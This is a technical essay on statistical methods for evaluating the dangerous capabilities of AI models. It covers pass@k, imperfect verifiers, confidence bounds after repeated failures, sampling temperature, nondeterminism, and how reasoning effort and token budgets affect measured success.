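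Iyengar gives an exact formula for what an imperfect verifier costs. Let the verifier accept a right answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f, and submit a random answer from those accepted. The chance that a sample is both right and accepted is a = τp. The chance that it is accepted at all is s = τp + f(1 − p). After N samples, the probability of submitting a right answer is

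$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

The part in brackets approaches 1 as N grows, so the chance of success can never exceed a/s, the share of accepted answers that are right. If p is again 2% and the verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, this ceiling is only 28%, because wrong answers are 49 times as common as right ones. Fifty samples give a 27% chance of submitting a right answer, compared with a pass@50 of 64%. Taking more samples would add almost nothing, but cutting f from 5% to 0.5% would raise the ceiling to about 80%.

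Under this rule, success levels off but never falls. Submitting the top-scoring answer can be worse, because a large pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the scorer badly overrates. In Iyengar's results, a score combining several weak verifiers picked right answers 86% to 93% of the time on one maths test. On a science test it did so about 43% of the time, below the 46% to 49% from accepting or rejecting answers with a single call to a model acting as judge. Adding more judges doesn't reliably help, because they make many of the same mistakes. A third of the wrong maths answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

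A wrong answer may also do more harm than no answer. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used HumanEval's original unit tests as the verifier and a much more thorough set of tests to determine which programs were correct. They gave each correct program a reward of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each faulty one that passed the original tests. With realistic penalties, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even though they subtracted nothing for generating the samples. The reward fell beyond that point because problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and on hard problems a program that passes is more likely to be faulty.

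They also found that programs from weaker models were more likely to be faulty after passing the original tests. Iyengar found that the chance of a wrong program passing rises with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. These findings are compatible because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but its mistakes look more like correct work. An evaluator therefore can't measure a verifier's error rate on one model and assume it holds for another.

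### Getting the samples

Some interfaces have a parameter, often called n, that returns several answers to one request. An evaluator loses little if the developer leaves it out, because sending the same request n times also gives n draws from the same distribution, provided the prompt and settings stay the same and sampling is actually random. The parameter would be little use for agents anyway. In Brown and colleagues' software repair tests, one sample was an entire exchange between the model and its tools, so each attempt had to start from scratch.

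Quotas, price and time limit how many samples an evaluator can draw. *PythonSaga* (2024) notes that the developers of StarCoder, an open coding model, tested open models with 200 samples per problem but models behind an API with only 20, which is too few to estimate pass@100 without extrapolating. Brown and colleagues stopped at 250 attempts per bug report to save money, although one attempt with the DeepSeek model cost less than a cent, compared with 13 cents for GPT-4o and 17 cents for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model solved more of the reports than one attempt with either of the others, for under a third of the money. The same models can therefore rank differently depending on whether each is given the same number of attempts or the same amount of money.

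Time matters most when testing agents. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra took an average of 4.3 minutes per attempt. At that speed, 100 attempts at each of their 105 tasks would take 31 days if run one after another. That is longer than the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues propose for an evaluation, but running ten attempts at a time would take only about three days. Whether the test was possible would therefore depend on the evaluator's quota for simultaneous requests.

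A tight quota can also lower p. METR's guidelines on elicitation describe an agent that waits so long for the model that the thing it was interacting with expires. METR classes this as a spurious failure and tells evaluators to correct it, for example by rerunning the task.

### What a run of failures proves

An evaluator who sees no successes can't conclude that p is zero, only that it is probably small. The usual 95% upper bound is the largest p that would still produce n straight failures 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

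$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

with the approximation holding once n is reasonably large. Now suppose that p equals this bound and somebody makes another n attempts. They fail every time with probability 0.05, so they have a 95% chance of at least one success, whatever n is.

| Failures in a row | Upper bound on p | Chance of success in 10 more attempts at that bound | Chance in 100 more attempts |
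|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 10 | 26% | 95% | over 99% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

Five failures therefore rule out very little. Even after ten failures, the model's true success rate on a task could be 25%, and at that rate an attacker with ten attempts would probably solve it.

The 95% figure is the worst case consistent with the data and shouldn't be read as a forecast. If the evaluator initially considered every value of p equally likely, the chance of at least one success in n more attempts after n failures would be just under one half. For a task that looks far beyond the model, a sensible starting belief would put more weight on small values of p and give a lower figure. But anyone who relies on such a belief in a safety case should state it, because much of the support for the conclusion then comes from the belief rather than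 the test.

Ruling out a risk takes far more attempts than finding it. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with k attempts has at most a 10% chance of success, an evaluator needs about 28 failures and no successes for each attempt the attacker can make, or more than 2,800 failures for 100 attempts. Spreading the failures over several tasks gives weaker evidence about each task. Ten failures on each of twenty tasks put the average success rate below about 1.5%, but the rate on any single task could still be as high as 26%, and that task may be the dangerous one.

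The bound also applies only to attempts under the same conditions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) scores agents on two budgets, the number of attempts and the number of rounds of interaction with the environment. Resampling cannot recover some of the gains from more rounds. If an agent needs ten commands to find a password but may issue only five, it will fail even in a thousand attempts because of the cap. Longer reasoning raises a similar problem because it may change p in a way that more attempts with short reasoning would not reveal.

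### Predicting large k from few samples

Few evaluators can draw thousands of samples per task, so several groups have tried to predict pass@k at large k from a small number of samples. The most common method is to calculate pass@k for the values of k within reach, plot −log(pass@k) against k on logarithmic scales, and extend the best-fitting straight line to larger k. Kazdan and colleagues object that the method requires independent points, but these all come from the same samples, and that some are noisier than others. The straight line also assumes a power law, which may not hold, or may hold only at values of k beyond the data.

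Their own method fits a beta distribution to the success rates of the tasks, using the number of successes and attempts on each. If the fitted parameters are α and β, the prediction is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{B(\alpha,\,\beta+k)}{B(\alpha,\,\beta)}$$

where B is the beta function, a standard mathematical function. With α = 1 and β = 49, this gives the 51% at k = 50 in the earlier table. They also stop dividing the samples evenly. The next sample always goes to the task with the fewest successes so far, and among those to the task with the fewest attempts. Learning whether the model solves an easy task 25% or 75% of the time does almost nothing for a prediction at k = 1,000.

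Kazdan and colleagues tested this on existing collections with 10,000 samples per problem, including maths and coding problems. They gave each method a small part of the data and compared its predictions with the full set. The straight-line method was poor and often predicted success rates above 100%. Schaeffer and colleagues' earlier way of fitting a distribution gave predictions that were consistently too low at large k. The new method was the most accurate.

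Iyengar's results are less favourable to fitting distributions. In predictions for up to 8,192 samples from 32 samples per problem, a power law missed coverage by 2.6 percentage points on average and Iyengar's own method, also based on a beta distribution, by 3.3. When an imperfect verifier chose the answer, Iyengar's method missed by only 1.9 points, while the power law missed by 7.6 because it kept predicting growth after success had levelled off. Kazdan and colleagues expect power laws to do better with more data, so the best method probably depends on how many samples the evaluator has and how the answers are checked.

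An average error of two or three points is small enough to predict roughly how a model's score on a whole test would grow with more attempts, but it gives much less assurance about a single task. If the model has never solved a task, these methods can only estimate its success rate from the other tasks, and a smooth beta distribution gives every task some chance of success. The methods also all assume that attempts are independent. A real attacker would read the error message from one failure before trying again, so even an accurate forecast of pass@1,000 could understate what they achieve in far fewer attempts.

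### Does pass@k reward lucky guesses?

On some tasks, taking more samples raises the score through luck alone. Random guessing on a question with four options gives a pass@10 of 94%. Brown and colleagues point out that any model giving every sequence a non-zero probability would solve every problem with unlimited samples. A pass@k score is therefore meaningful only if somebody could afford k attempts and the answer is too long to hit by chance. Evaluators shouldn't use pass@k for multiple-choice questions, because those are easy to guess. It is suitable for tasks such as writing a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), which is far too long to produce by chance, provided k is affordable.

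Even then, a model might reach a right answer by bad reasoning. Brown and colleagues checked 105 written solutions to school maths problems, all with answers marked correct, and judged more than 90% of them to be sound. They read 15 solutions to the hardest problems, which the model solved at most 10% of the time. Eleven were sound, one was not, and the other three were for a problem whose official answer was wrong. This is good evidence that rare successes can come from sound reasoning, although it covers only five hard problems and a small model from 2024.

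Scoring errors are a more serious source of luck. Suppose a faulty test passes a wrong program 5% of the time. If a model submits 50 wrong programs, there is a 92% chance that at least one will pass, and the evaluator will record a capability that the model lacks. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that gave inconsistent results, though removing those problems barely changed their findings. METR treats successes on very hard tasks, and scores that vary widely between runs, as signs that a lucky guess may be enough to succeed. Evaluators can check for luck by reading the transcripts of successful attempts, and if a model succeeds twice in a hundred attempts, they have only two to read. Genuine successes can still indicate a risk, even if they are rare.

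### Choosing k for a particular threat

The right k depends on how many attempts the attacker can make and how well they can recognise a success. Developers use different values. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison of 2025 models, Anthropic reports pass@5 for long written virology tasks and OpenAI reports pass@12 for hacking challenges. Google DeepMind reports 10 to 50 attempts in cybersecurity tests.

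The largest values of k make sense for software exploits. An attacker with a copy of the target can automatically run and check each attempt, so the verifier is close to perfect and failures cost little beyond compute. If p is 1%, pass@12 is 11% but pass@500 is over 99%, so a developer who tests only 12 attempts learns little about what an attacker who can pay for 500 could do. The evaluator should estimate what the attacker would spend, divide it by the cost of an attempt, and either test at that k or state how far below it the test stopped.

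A large k is harder to justify when the attacker has only a live target. Failed intrusions may alert the defenders, so each failure carries a penalty, as in the experiments by Stroebl and colleagues, and the attacker may get only a few tries. An evaluator could still allow many attempts at the parts an attacker can rehearse in private, but only a few at the final step.

Attempts also add up across the many users of a publicly released model. METR says that relevant threat models for a widely deployed model may include users trying many different approaches. If a million attempts each had a one-in-a-million chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be 63%. This calculation overstates the risk if most users mean no harm, and understates it if the few who do are skilled or share what works. Pass@k also doesn't cover attackers who can train the model further. *A Hierarchical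 Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) stresses that pass@k neither predicts nor bounds performance after training.

For laboratory work, an evaluation needs to count drafts and trials separately, because a model can write a protocol with little effort but testing one takes materials, skill and perhaps weeks. Suppose 20% of a model's protocols would work and the attacker can run only three trials. Trying three drafts at random gives them a 49% chance of at least one success. If they first screen a large pool of drafts, accepting 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones, then 43% of the accepted drafts would work and three trials give an 81% chance. If they can't tell good drafts from bad, their chance stays at 49% however large the pool is. For this kind of threat, a pass@100 score would greatly overstate the danger. A small k, such as Anthropic's five, is easier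 to defend, but the evaluator also needs to measure how well a person with the attacker's training, or another model helping them, can screen the drafts.

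## How temperature and other sampling rules change the result

The chance of at least one success in k attempts depends on the success rate of a single attempt, which depends on how the sampling algorithm picks tokens. At a low temperature the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so if that answer is wrong, 100 attempts are little more likely to succeed than one. Raising the temperature makes the attempts more varied, but it also puts more bad tokens in each one, and any of them can break a program.

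Suppose a solution needs one unlikely choice, a token whose logit is 4 below its only rival's, and fifty routine tokens, each with a logit 5 above its rival's. With two options at every step, the softmax gives

$$p(T) = \frac{1}{1+e^{4/T}} \times \left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-5/T}}\right)^{50}$$

| Temperature | Unlikely choice is right | All fifty routine tokens are right | Whole attempt succeeds (p) | At least one success in 100 |
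|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03% | 99.8% | 0.03% | 3% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 71% | 1.3% | 73% |
| 2 | 12% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 21% |

The best temperature here is about 1.2, which gives an 80% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. An evaluator who tested only at 0.5 would probably report that the model can't do the task.

The example is simplified. Real models choose among many thousands of tokens, tasks can usually be solved in more than one way, and most odd tokens do no harm. If every odd token ruined the answer, a model at T = 1 would complete 1,000 routine tokens successfully only about 0.1% of the time. But reasoning models produce far longer texts and still reach right answers, partly because they can notice and correct mistakes.

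### Why the best temperature depends on k

Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for a 679-million-parameter version of Codex was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. They attributed the difference to the greater variety of samples at higher temperatures.

Variety can't be the whole explanation, because for a single task the best temperature doesn't depend on k at all. If attempts are independent, pass@k always rises with p, so whichever temperature gives the highest p is best for one attempt and for a thousand. The shift appears only when the evaluator averages over tasks of different difficulty. Add to the example an easy task that needs only the fifty routine tokens. The average score on the two tasks is then:

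| Temperature | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 52% |
| 1 | 36% | 86% |
| 2 | 1% | 53% |

With one attempt, nearly all the score comes from the easy task, which the model solves more often at a low temperature. With 100 attempts, the model solves the easy task at temperatures of both 0.5 and 1, so which temperature scores higher depends on the hard task.

*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) defines a task's hardness as H = −1/ln(1 − p), where p is the chance of success on a single attempt. H is roughly 1/p when p is small, and it is the number of attempts that gives a 63% chance of at least one success. With a budget of k attempts, one more attempt helps most on tasks where H equals k. If k = αH, the benefit is αe^(1−α) times that maximum, which is about 0.1% of it when H is a tenth of k and about 25% when H is ten times k. The temperature that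 suits a budget of k attempts is therefore mostly the one that suits tasks with a hardness near k.

Later work broadly agrees with Chen and colleagues. In *Piloting Copilot, Codex, and StarCoder2* (2022), the best temperature for Codex on HumanEval was low for pass@1, 0.6 for pass@10 and between 0.6 and 0.8 for pass@100. When the prompt hid the function's name, the best temperature reached 1.0 for both pass@10 and pass@100. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) reports that 0.8 was too high for pass@100 with a 2.7-billion-parameter model. *CarBoN* (2025) also finds that the best temperature is higher for harder problems and for larger numbers of samples. But in *S** (2025), a paper on code generation, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 0.95 brought no further gain.

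The best temperature isn't known in advance, so some researchers test several. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024) drew 1,000 samples per problem at each of five temperatures and reported the best result for each k, which it calls a "temperature oracle". This suits a capability test, which measures how well the model can do, but it takes five times as many samples. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (Du, Yang and Welleck, 2025) describes a method that takes less compute. It measures the entropy of the model's token probabilities, meaning how spread out they are, at a range of temperatures. Entropy rises slowly at first, then sharply as the text becomes incoherent, and the method picks a temperature near that turning point. It works without graded answers but requires access to the token probabilities.

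### Several temperatures or one?

Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, argue that different tasks need very different temperatures, which would make it more important to test a range of them. They drew 1,024 samples per problem at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one sample at zero, from four small Qwen3 models. Average accuracy hardly changed with temperature, in line with an earlier result by Matthew Renze that they cite, but the set of hard problems solved at least once did change. Pooling the samples from all the temperatures solved 7.3 percentage points more problems than 1,024 samples at T = 0.6.

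That comparison is uneven because the pooled runs had about twelve times as many samples. Wu and colleagues checked whether this mattered for one model on AIME 2025, a maths competition with 30 problems. After they used GPT-5 to discard correct answers reached by bad reasoning, going from 1,024 to 13,312 samples at a single temperature solved no more problems. Spreading samples across temperatures solved two more. This is a fair control, but two problems is a small difference. Their case study is even weaker evidence. The model solved one problem twice in 1,024 attempts at T = 0.7 and never at T = 0.9, but if the true rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, all 1,024 attempts would still fail about 13% of the time.

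Orly and colleagues had much more data, typically 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, and reached a more modest conclusion. Mixing temperatures beats any one fixed value by about 10% for at least some k, but most of the advantage disappears once the single temperature is tuned to k. To see why, suppose p is small and two tasks have different best temperatures. Splitting the attempts between those temperatures gives each task half of its attempts at its best temperature, while a single compromise temperature gives it all of its attempts at a somewhat worse one. Splitting wins only if the compromise cuts the success rate by more than half, which is rare for tasks of similar difficulty.

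Some of their results on coding problems show how much a single wrong temperature lowers performance. GPT-OSS 20B is an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and Mistral 7B Instruct is an older model not trained for reasoning.

| Model and attempts | T = 0.1 | T = 0.3 | T = 1 | T = 2 | Best single temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, one | 34.4% | 37.2% | 40.2% | 0.7% | 40.8% (T = 0.9) |
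| GPT-OSS 20B, 512 | 81.4% | 91.9% | 96.7% | 16.9% | 96.9% (T = 0.9) |
| Mistral 7B, one | 17.8% | 18.6% | 14.3% | under 0.1% | 18.6% (T = 0.3) |
| Mistral 7B, 512 | 37.3% | 66.0% | 89.1% | 4.4% | 89.1% (T = 1) |

For Mistral, the temperature that scored best with one attempt scored 23 points below the best temperature at 512 attempts. For GPT-OSS, 0.8 or 0.9 was best at every number of attempts, and temperatures from about 0.7 to 1.1 scored within a few points of the best. Temperature made even less difference for GPT-OSS on a set of 500 maths problems, where the best single temperature beat spreading 1,024 attempts evenly over sixteen temperatures by 0.3%.

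Orly and colleagues also found that a temperature chosen on questions easier or harder than the test questions usually still worked well. An evaluator might therefore tune the temperature on harmless tasks before starting on the dangerous ones, though I would be careful about reusing it on a different kind of task.

On Hi-ToM, a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs, Qwen3-8B did best at a temperature of 3, while the best temperatures for coding with many attempts were 1.1 to 1.3. Guessing probably explains much of the difference, since Hi-ToM is multiple-choice.

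### Top-k, top-p and min-p

Three other common rules remove unlikely tokens before the draw:

- Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. (This k has nothing to do with the one in pass@k.)
- Top-p keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.95.
- Min-p drops any token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the leading token's, so it removes more when the model is confident.

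These rules limit the errors that a higher temperature causes, but they can also remove a token the model needs. In the worked example at T = 1, the needed token has a probability of 1.8% and its rival 98.2%. A top-p of 0.95 keeps only the rival, so every attempt fails. A top-p of 0.99 keeps the needed token and removes the wrong option at all fifty routine steps, which raises the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts from 73% to 84%.

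Any temperature above zero leaves every token some chance of being sampled, so more attempts can make up for a poorly chosen temperature. But if a cut-off such as top-p excludes every sequence of tokens that would solve a task, more attempts won't help. A model that fails a task a thousand times with a top-p of 0.95 might therefore still solve it without the cut-off.

### Greedy decoding, seeds and replication

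Greedy decoding, the usual meaning of temperature 0, takes the token with the highest logit at every step. In principle it always gives the same answer to a given prompt, so a task's pass@100 equals its pass@1. Orly and colleagues found many easy questions that a model gets wrong under greedy decoding but usually gets right with a little randomness.

Identical requests at temperature 0 can produce different answers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. In an extreme case from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. According to the company Thinking Machines Lab, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the order varies on a shared server mainly because the software processes requests in batches whose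 size depends on how busy the server is. A tiny difference in the logits is enough to reverse the ranking of two nearly equal tokens, and everything after that point may then differ.

Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), an article from a company that sells code-editing models, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. It also reports that software that keeps the calculation the same at every batch size removes the variation but adds about 34% overhead. Developers could offer this option to evaluators, but it would slow long tests.

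A seed is the number that starts the random number generator. The same seed produces the same sequence of random draws, but the draws lead to the same text only if the probabilities are also the same, which a shared server doesn't guarantee. Seeds are useful for tracking down faults but don't change p. An evaluator who reuses one seed for every attempt may get 100 near-copies of a single sample.

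An evaluator who wants to replicate a developer's result should compare success rates rather than transcripts. If the developer reports 30 successes in 100 attempts at a task and the evaluator gets 22, the gap is about 1.3 standard errors, which chance can easily produce. The comparison is meaningful only if both use the same temperature, cut-offs, prompt, model version and reasoning effort, but they don't need the same seed.

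### Does a fixed temperature hide much?

Several developers no longer let customers change the temperature of their reasoning models. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends the default of 1.0 because the models' reasoning is "optimized for the default setting", and warns that lower values may cause loops or worse performance on hard maths. Google later went further with Gemini 3.6 Flash, for which it ignores temperature, top_p and top_k, and suggests that customers who want more predictable output use explicit system instructions. Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* suggests using the thinking level and a fixed output format instead. These substitutes are for people who used a low temperature to get uniform answers. An evaluator looking for a rare success may want more variety, and the warning about values below 1.0 is not a reason to avoid higher ones.

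There is still a reasonable case that evaluators lose little by using the default temperature. Reinforcement learning has a model attempt many problems and strengthens whatever led to success. The model makes those attempts at a particular temperature, so what it learns should work best near that temperature. The default is also the realistic setting for an attacker who uses the public interface and can't change it. It is less realistic for someone who has stolen the weights and can choose any temperature.

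The figures for GPT-OSS 20B support this case. Fixing the temperature at 1 lowers the model's score by 0.6 percentage points with one attempt and by 0.2 with 512. Even Mistral, which loses about a quarter of its pass@1 score, loses nothing with 512 attempts.

But a default of 1 isn't right for every model trained this way. Wu and colleagues ran Polaris-4B-Preview, a version of Qwen3-4B with extra reinforcement learning, at T = 1.4, the value its developers recommend. They compared it with the original Qwen3-4B, using long reasoning for both. The original didn't quite match Polaris at any single temperature, but when its samples from temperatures between 0 and 1.4 were pooled, it solved 27 of the 30 AIME problems, as many as Polaris. Temperature may therefore still affect which problems a model solves when it reasons at length. However, the pooled runs again had many more samples, which could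 also explain the gain. Wu and colleagues also didn't try Polaris at other temperatures, so the experiment doesn't show how it would perform at 1.

The evidence also lacks coverage of the cases that matter most for dangerous capability tests. All these models are small and open. On the maths and Hi-ToM questions, Orly and colleagues ran their models without a separate reasoning stage and capped each answer at 4,096 tokens or fewer, so any step-by-step working had to fit within that limit. They also left out every question that a model solved less than once in 1,000 attempts at its best temperature. The useful range of temperatures is likely to be narrowest on those questions, since they found that it shrinks slowly as questions get harder. The average over hundreds of problems may hardly change even when one particular task goes from possible to practically impossible.

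For most tasks, an evaluator can compensate for a fixed temperature by drawing more samples. When p is small, halving it roughly doubles the number of attempts needed for the same chance of success. In the worked example, an evaluator held at T = 1 instead of the best value of 1.2 needs about 1.2 times as many attempts, while one held at 0.5 needs nearly 50 times as many. A default close to the best value is therefore a minor limitation if the developer allows enough samples. The evaluator still needs to know what the default is and whether a top-p or similar cut-off also applies.

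## How reasoning effort and token budgets change the result

More samples can make up for a poorly chosen temperature, but not for a token limit that ends every attempt before the model finishes. Evaluators therefore also need to know how long the model worked on each attempt and why it stopped.

### Effort levels and token caps

Developers disclose that an effort level guides the amount of reasoning without fixing it, but little else about how it works inside a model. Asking for a specific number of tokens isn't much more precise. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) requested reasoning budgets such as 1,024 or 4,096 tokens from Claude and several open models, and found only a modest correlation between the requested budget and the length of the reasoning. Evaluators should record the number of tokens the model used as well as the level they selected.

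A hard token cap stops the model at the limit, even mid-calculation, so a single answer may be incomplete or missing. For an agent, several limits can apply at once. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested models at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government evaluator. In their main experiment, they used a high effort level, allowed up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per model call, and set a total budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. They chose 16,000 because accuracy on one test of academic questions reportedly peaks there, but that limit may be too low for other kinds of task.

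The total budget includes everything the model reads, and at each step the software sends the model a record of the work so far. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step and 100,000 at the hundredth. Over the 100 steps it reads about 5 million tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. At this rate, a budget of 10 million tokens would last about 140 steps. Compaction, which replaces the older part of the record with a summary, makes the budget last longer and keeps the record short enough for the model to read at once.

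How much a token cut-off lowers the score depends on whether the test gives partial credit. The Last Ones, one of AISI's tests, simulates a network attack with 32 steps. An agent that runs out of tokens after step 20 gets credit for 20 steps, while a pass/fail test would score the same run as zero.

Evaluators can separate failures caused by the token cap from other failures by reporting why each run ended. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run when the agent submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. When they told agents whether each submission was correct, 39% of the unsolved runs on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, ended because the tokens ran out. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, only 1% did, and the rest ended because the agent repeated its answer. Failures that end in repetition are better evidence that the model can't do the task than failures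 that end when the tokens run out.

### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator can spend extra tokens on a longer attempt (sequential compute) or on more attempts (parallel compute). Snell and colleagues argued in 2024 that letting a model reason for longer can improve its results more than making the model larger. In 2025, *s1*, by Muennighoff and colleagues, used "budget forcing" to control how long an open model reasoned. This meant either cutting the reasoning off or adding the word "Wait" where the model would have stopped, so that it continued. An outside evaluator usually can't do this with a closed model, because it requires writing into reasoning text that the developer keeps hidden.

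Let F(t) be the probability that one attempt succeeds within t tokens. If an evaluator divides a budget of B tokens equally between k independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$P(k) = 1 - \left(1 - F(B/k)\right)^k$$

Suppose the budget is 10 million tokens. The table compares an intrusion that takes many steps with a puzzle that depends mostly on the model's first idea. The values of F are invented.

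| How the evaluator divides 10M tokens | Intrusion: one attempt | Intrusion: at least one success | Puzzle: one attempt | Puzzle: at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt of 10M | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 attempts of 5M | 35% | 58% | 24% | 42% |
| 5 attempts of 2M | 10% | 41% | 22% | 71% |
| 10 attempts of 1M | 2% | 18% | 20% | 89% |

For the intrusion, two attempts are best, and ten are much worse than one because hardly any of the ten gets far enough. For the puzzle, a model that starts badly rarely recovers, so fresh starts help far more than extra length. In general, if F(B) is the probability that an attempt of length B succeeds, two half-length attempts beat one full-length attempt when F(B/2) is greater than 1 − √(1 − F(B)). For example, if the full-length attempt succeeds half the time, each half-length attempt needs a success rate above 29%.

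Evaluators don't know F in advance, but they can estimate it roughly from a few long runs. A 10-million-token run that succeeds after 3 million tokens would also have succeeded with any budget above 3 million. Short runs provide no such information about longer ones, so it makes sense to start with long runs and decide afterwards how to divide the remaining tokens. This only works if the agent doesn't know its budget, since an agent that does may pace itself differently.

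McFadyen and colleagues reanalysed their runs in this way. At the largest budget, splitting the tokens across ten attempts rather than using them all in one raised the average success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems. Ten attempts began to outperform one at a total of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath and 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models gained less from extra attempts. On FrontierMath, the three newest did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, though the sample had only twelve problems.

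Like pass@k, these figures apply only when somebody can recognise a success. Even the "single" attempt allowed up to 999 submissions, and an agent got credit if any of them was right.

Developers also have to choose between many short runs and fewer long ones. According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro on machine-learning research used both 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours. Each set adds up to about 32 hours, so a report that gave only the total would not show the number or length of the runs.

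### The same model at different effort levels

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, publishes some of the clearest comparisons. Its ARC-AGI-3 test consists of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and total costs for one model at six effort levels. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between steps and uses compaction.

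| Effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

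With the Standard harness, an evaluator who tested only at low effort would have measured little more than a quarter of the score at max. More effort didn't always raise the score, since the model scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort. With the Provider Adapter harness, effort made almost no difference, perhaps because a model that keeps its earlier reasoning doesn't have to work everything out again at each step. The difference between high and max with that harness is small enough that it could easily be chance.

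Higher effort was also usually cheaper. With the Standard harness, the "max" setting cost about half as much as "none", probably because better plans need fewer moves and the model rereads the record at each move. An evaluator who picks a low level to save money may therefore spend more and get a lower score. However, evaluators won't learn much more about effort in the strongest models from ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at nearly 98%.

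On other tests, effort makes less difference and costs more. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, ran Claude Fable 5.1 at five effort levels on its Intelligence Index, which combines the results of many tests. Output rose from 13.1 million tokens at low to 143.7 million at max, while the score rose from 58 to 66, or about 2.3 points for each doubling of tokens. Going from xhigh to max added one point and raised the cost per task by 38%. On a different version of the index, reported in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*, xhigh scored highest, so max may not add anything.

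The gain from effort varies widely even for a single model. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at both high and max effort, and that its ARC-AGI-2 score rose only from 88.3% to 90.4%. But on a test of professional work, Artificial Analysis found a gap of 407 Elo points between the model's effort levels. On the usual Elo rating scale, a gap that large means judges would prefer the better setting's work about 91% of the time.

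### Why one setting can't stand for a model

The same reasoning effort setting can produce different amounts of reasoning in different models. GPT-5.6 Sol at medium used 12 million tokens on the Intelligence Index, slightly fewer than Fable 5.1 used at low. Testing both at medium would therefore give Fable more tokens. Matching them by tokens or cost is fairer, although token counts aren't perfectly comparable, because developers split text into tokens differently and one model may need fewer words to make the same argument.

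The available effort settings can change between model versions. Artificial Analysis notes that GPT-5.6 introduced a max level, so its highest setting isn't equivalent to its predecessor's. The default effort level also changed between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, so a trend measured at the default would mix changes in the model with changes in how long it reasons.

Evaluators can't always test every effort level they can select. ARC Prize ran Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 only at high because the testing window was short. For the earlier Opus 4.8, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.2% on ARC-AGI-2 at low effort, 71.7% at medium and 72.1% at high, but no score at max because requests to Anthropic's interface kept timing out. The small gain from medium to high suggests that max would have added little, but a safety case that depends on the model's maximum performance still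 needs a measured score at max.

Developers can also test in ways that outsiders cannot easily copy. According to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.5 take the two-hour exam it gives to engineering candidates. The model used high effort, a 64,000-token thinking budget and "parallel test-time compute", and it beat every human who had taken the exam. A customer could run several attempts at high effort, but to copy the test they would also need to know how many Anthropic ran and how it chose or combined the answers. ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra include the effort level "none", which OpenAI's public guide doesn't offer for that model, so a customer following the guide couldn't repeat that test.

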